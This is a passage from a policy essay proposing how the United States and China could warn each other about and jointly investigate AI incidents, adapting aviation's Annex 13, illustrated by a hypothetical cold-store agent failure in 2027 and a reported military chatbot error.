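The definition is the easiest of these to adopt. Elmgren and Koh suggest building a standard notification form from existing work, such as the OECD's common reporting framework and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Officials could agree on a form without agreeing on a threshold. They could then fill it in separately for the same ten past incidents and compare their answers, which could teach them more about their disagreements than another round of talks would.

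Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that poor visibility could cause confusion. They would still open the channel now, because building it takes time and AI risks are growing quickly. This seems right as long as neither side treats the other's silence as a sign that nothing has happened. Until companies must report incidents, a government that sends no warning may have no incident to report, may be hiding one, or may not know about one, and the other government cannot tell which. The governments should therefore start work on requiring companies to report when they open the channel.

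China is ahead on logs, at least on paper, but its six-month rule covers records of how a network operates. A company could therefore keep every log the law requires and still be unable to show what input its model had processed before it acted.

An independent investigator is the hardest part of Annex 13 to create for AI. China's investigator has weak independence even in aviation, because CAAC, which regulates airlines, also led the investigation of flight 5735.

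### A hypothetical incident, day by day

Suppose a company in Shanghai runs an AI agent on its own servers that manages cold stores for customers in several countries. On 9 January 2027 it updates the model. The old version converted temperatures to Fahrenheit for American equipment, but the new one sometimes fails to. On 11 January it sends a setting of 5, meaning 5°C, to a controller in Ohio that uses Fahrenheit. The store cools to -15°C and the insulin inside freezes, which can make it useless. Pharmacies dispense the insulin, and four people with diabetes die.

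The United States is the affected state and would lead the investigation. China is the developer, deployer and hosting state. The dates below follow Annex 13's deadlines where it sets them, and the other dates are assumptions.

| Date | Day | Step | Rule in Annex 13 | Lowest level that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | 0 | The store freezes | | |
| 15 January | 4 | The distributor finds the agent's command and tells the US government | None; depends on domestic law | Warning |
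| 16 January | 5 | The United States warns China | "Minimum of delay" (4.1) | Warning |
| 17 January | 6 | China acknowledges and sends what it knows about the update | As soon as possible (4.6) | Warning |
| 17 January | 6 | China orders the company to preserve its logs and both model versions, and names an accredited representative | 3.3 and 5.18, adapted | Full investigation |
| 10 February | 30 | The United States publishes a preliminary report | 30 days (5.4.6) | Full investigation |
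| 25 February | 45 | Investigators recommend that the company test every type of controller before an update | At any stage (6.8) | Full investigation |
| 9 March | 57 | Officials meet and compare accounts | None | Joint review |
| 26 May | 135 | China's answer to the recommendation is due | 90 days (6.10) | Full investigation |
| 8 October | 270 | China receives the draft Final Report | 6.3 | Full investigation |
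| 7 November | 300 | China's comments are due, or on 7 December if it asks for more time | 30 to 60 days (6.3) | Full investigation |
| 11 January 2028 | 365 | The United States publishes the Final Report, or a statement explaining its progress | 12 months if possible (6.5); anniversary (6.6) | Full investigation |

A warning-only arrangement would end on day 6. By then it might already have provided most of its benefit, because the company could restore the old version and other customers could check their stores. Customers in third countries would depend on the company to tell them, since the channel is bilateral. American officials would not know why the new version had failed, or whether the company's next update might fail too.

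The first four days are the weak point. No Chinese regulator would have known anything was wrong, so nothing would have triggered the duty that Bessent described. The Ohio distributor might never have told the US government that an AI agent was involved, since SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, not to pharmaceutical wholesalers. A spoiled batch would look like the result of an ordinary refrigeration fault until somebody read the controller's history.

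Joint review would establish more here than in most incidents, because the Ohio controller recorded the command it received and the Americans would have a record that the Chinese company had not written. On 9 March the two sides could compare it with the company's account of what the agent had sent. If they matched, officials could agree on what happened. The Americans would not find out why the company had released the update unless China chose to tell them. If the company's ordinary logs expired after 30 days, they would be gone before anyone met, so even joint review needs an early order to preserve them.

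In a full investigation, American investigators could go to Shanghai and watch engineers run both versions on the same instructions a few hundred times each. They might learn that the new version dropped the conversion in one run out of forty, and that the company's tests before release had used only Celsius equipment. The finding about the tests is more useful, because other companies may be making the same mistake. The Cyberspace Administration could turn the recommendation of 25 February into an order. In October, China could dispute the draft's analysis and have its comments published with the report.

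If China refused to admit the investigators, the United States could still publish a report based on the evidence in Ohio. The report would show what the agent did but not why, much as the NTSB's released data does for flight 5735.

### Models change faster than investigations finish

By October 2027 the Shanghai company might have replaced its model several times, so a critic could reasonably question spending a year investigating a version that is no longer in use.

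Most of the protection this timetable offers comes in the first 45 days. The same is true in aviation, as the early warnings about the 737 MAX showed. A faster Final Report on the Lion Air crash would hardly have helped, because no authority finishes a major investigation in the few months that separated the two MAX crashes.

The later report also has a different purpose. It deals with habits that companies carry from one model to the next, such as testing in one unit of temperature, relying on one sensor, or reviewing agents' runs weeks after they happen. Open-weight models may also keep running for years on other people's machines after their developers have moved on.

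The objection still holds for the deadline. Twelve months suits an industry whose products last thirty years, and most air accident investigations take longer than that. Under an AI agreement, countries could make the 30-day factual report compulsory, ask for a finding on causes within four months, and keep the anniversary statement for anything still unresolved. Shorter deadlines would produce thinner reports, and some governments would miss them anyway, but a thin report after four months would help the company's engineers more than a thorough one after a year.

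The company would also have to keep working copies of both versions until the Final Report appears. Storing the files costs little compared with training a model, but the company may have to maintain older software and set aside some engineers' time.

### Whether anyone can find the cause

Large neural networks are hard to interpret, so an AI investigation may never explain why the model dropped a conversion. Investigators could still identify causes under Annex 13, which defines them as actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination of these, that led to the accident. Failing to test an update is an omission, and a controller that accepts -15°C for a store full of insulin is a condition. Investigators could make recommendations about both without understanding the model's weights. Several of the factors that KNKT found in the Lion Air crash were also outside the software.

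Behaviour that never recurs is harder to investigate. If the agent froze one store and then behaved correctly through ten thousand reruns, investigators could not be sure they had recreated the original conditions. They should then report the cause as undetermined, as air accident investigators sometimes have to, and concentrate on the defences that failed. A company might keep poor records in the hope of this outcome, which is another reason to treat a missing log as a finding in itself.

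### Military systems

The military exclusion would leave out incidents like one from spring 2026. According to Wang's commentary, which relies on CNN's reporting of 18 September, an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

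Wang points out that the New York talks opened two days after CNN's story, though neither government has connected the two. An agreement that copied the Chicago Convention's exclusion of military aircraft would not have covered the incident, which would also have been awkward to handle through a civilian channel. Yet an early message ("we are no longer going to board your ship, and here is why we nearly did") could prevent a clash in this sort of event.

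Investigation rights should cover only civilian systems, because neither country's armed forces would accept the other's investigators. The warning channel can also include military incidents, because a warning does not give the other country access to the systems involved. Godek and Elmgren would include both military and civilian cybersecurity representatives, and would adapt existing defence channels to deal with military AI in the physical world. A warning about a military incident would still reveal something about how that military uses AI, and commanders will resist that.

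The Shenzhen understanding on military AI does not fill the gap. Bessent described it as an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. The promise might also add little, since humans were involved throughout the cargo ship incident and the operation nearly went ahead anyway.

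### Using an investigation to learn secrets

Each government has reasons to suspect the other's investigators. Wang reports that in September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Bessent has called some Chinese models "dangerous" and wants American laboratories to keep their lead. In the Ohio case the evidence would be Chinese, and Beijing might fear that American officials would bring home a list of weaknesses in Chinese software.

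How much information a country exposes depends on which level it adopts. A warning reveals that a version has a fault, and a joint review reveals whatever each side chooses to show. Only a full investigation gives the other side access to logs and supervised tests. One incident's logs would contain too few outputs to distill the model, and the limits already discussed for shared evidence would still apply.

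A government could exaggerate an incident, or provoke one, to get its people into a rival's laboratory. To reduce this risk, the agreement could require evidence of harm from records that the requesting government does not control, limit questions to the incident and the version of the AI system involved, and let the host's officials attend every session. These rules would also slow down honest investigators, and an intelligence service might still learn something useful from a week of talking to engineers.

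The two governments could reduce the risk further by starting with an incident that involves an open-weight model. Investigators on both sides could download the same files, run the same tests in their own countries, and compare results before either government had to decide whether to let the other's investigators into a laboratory.
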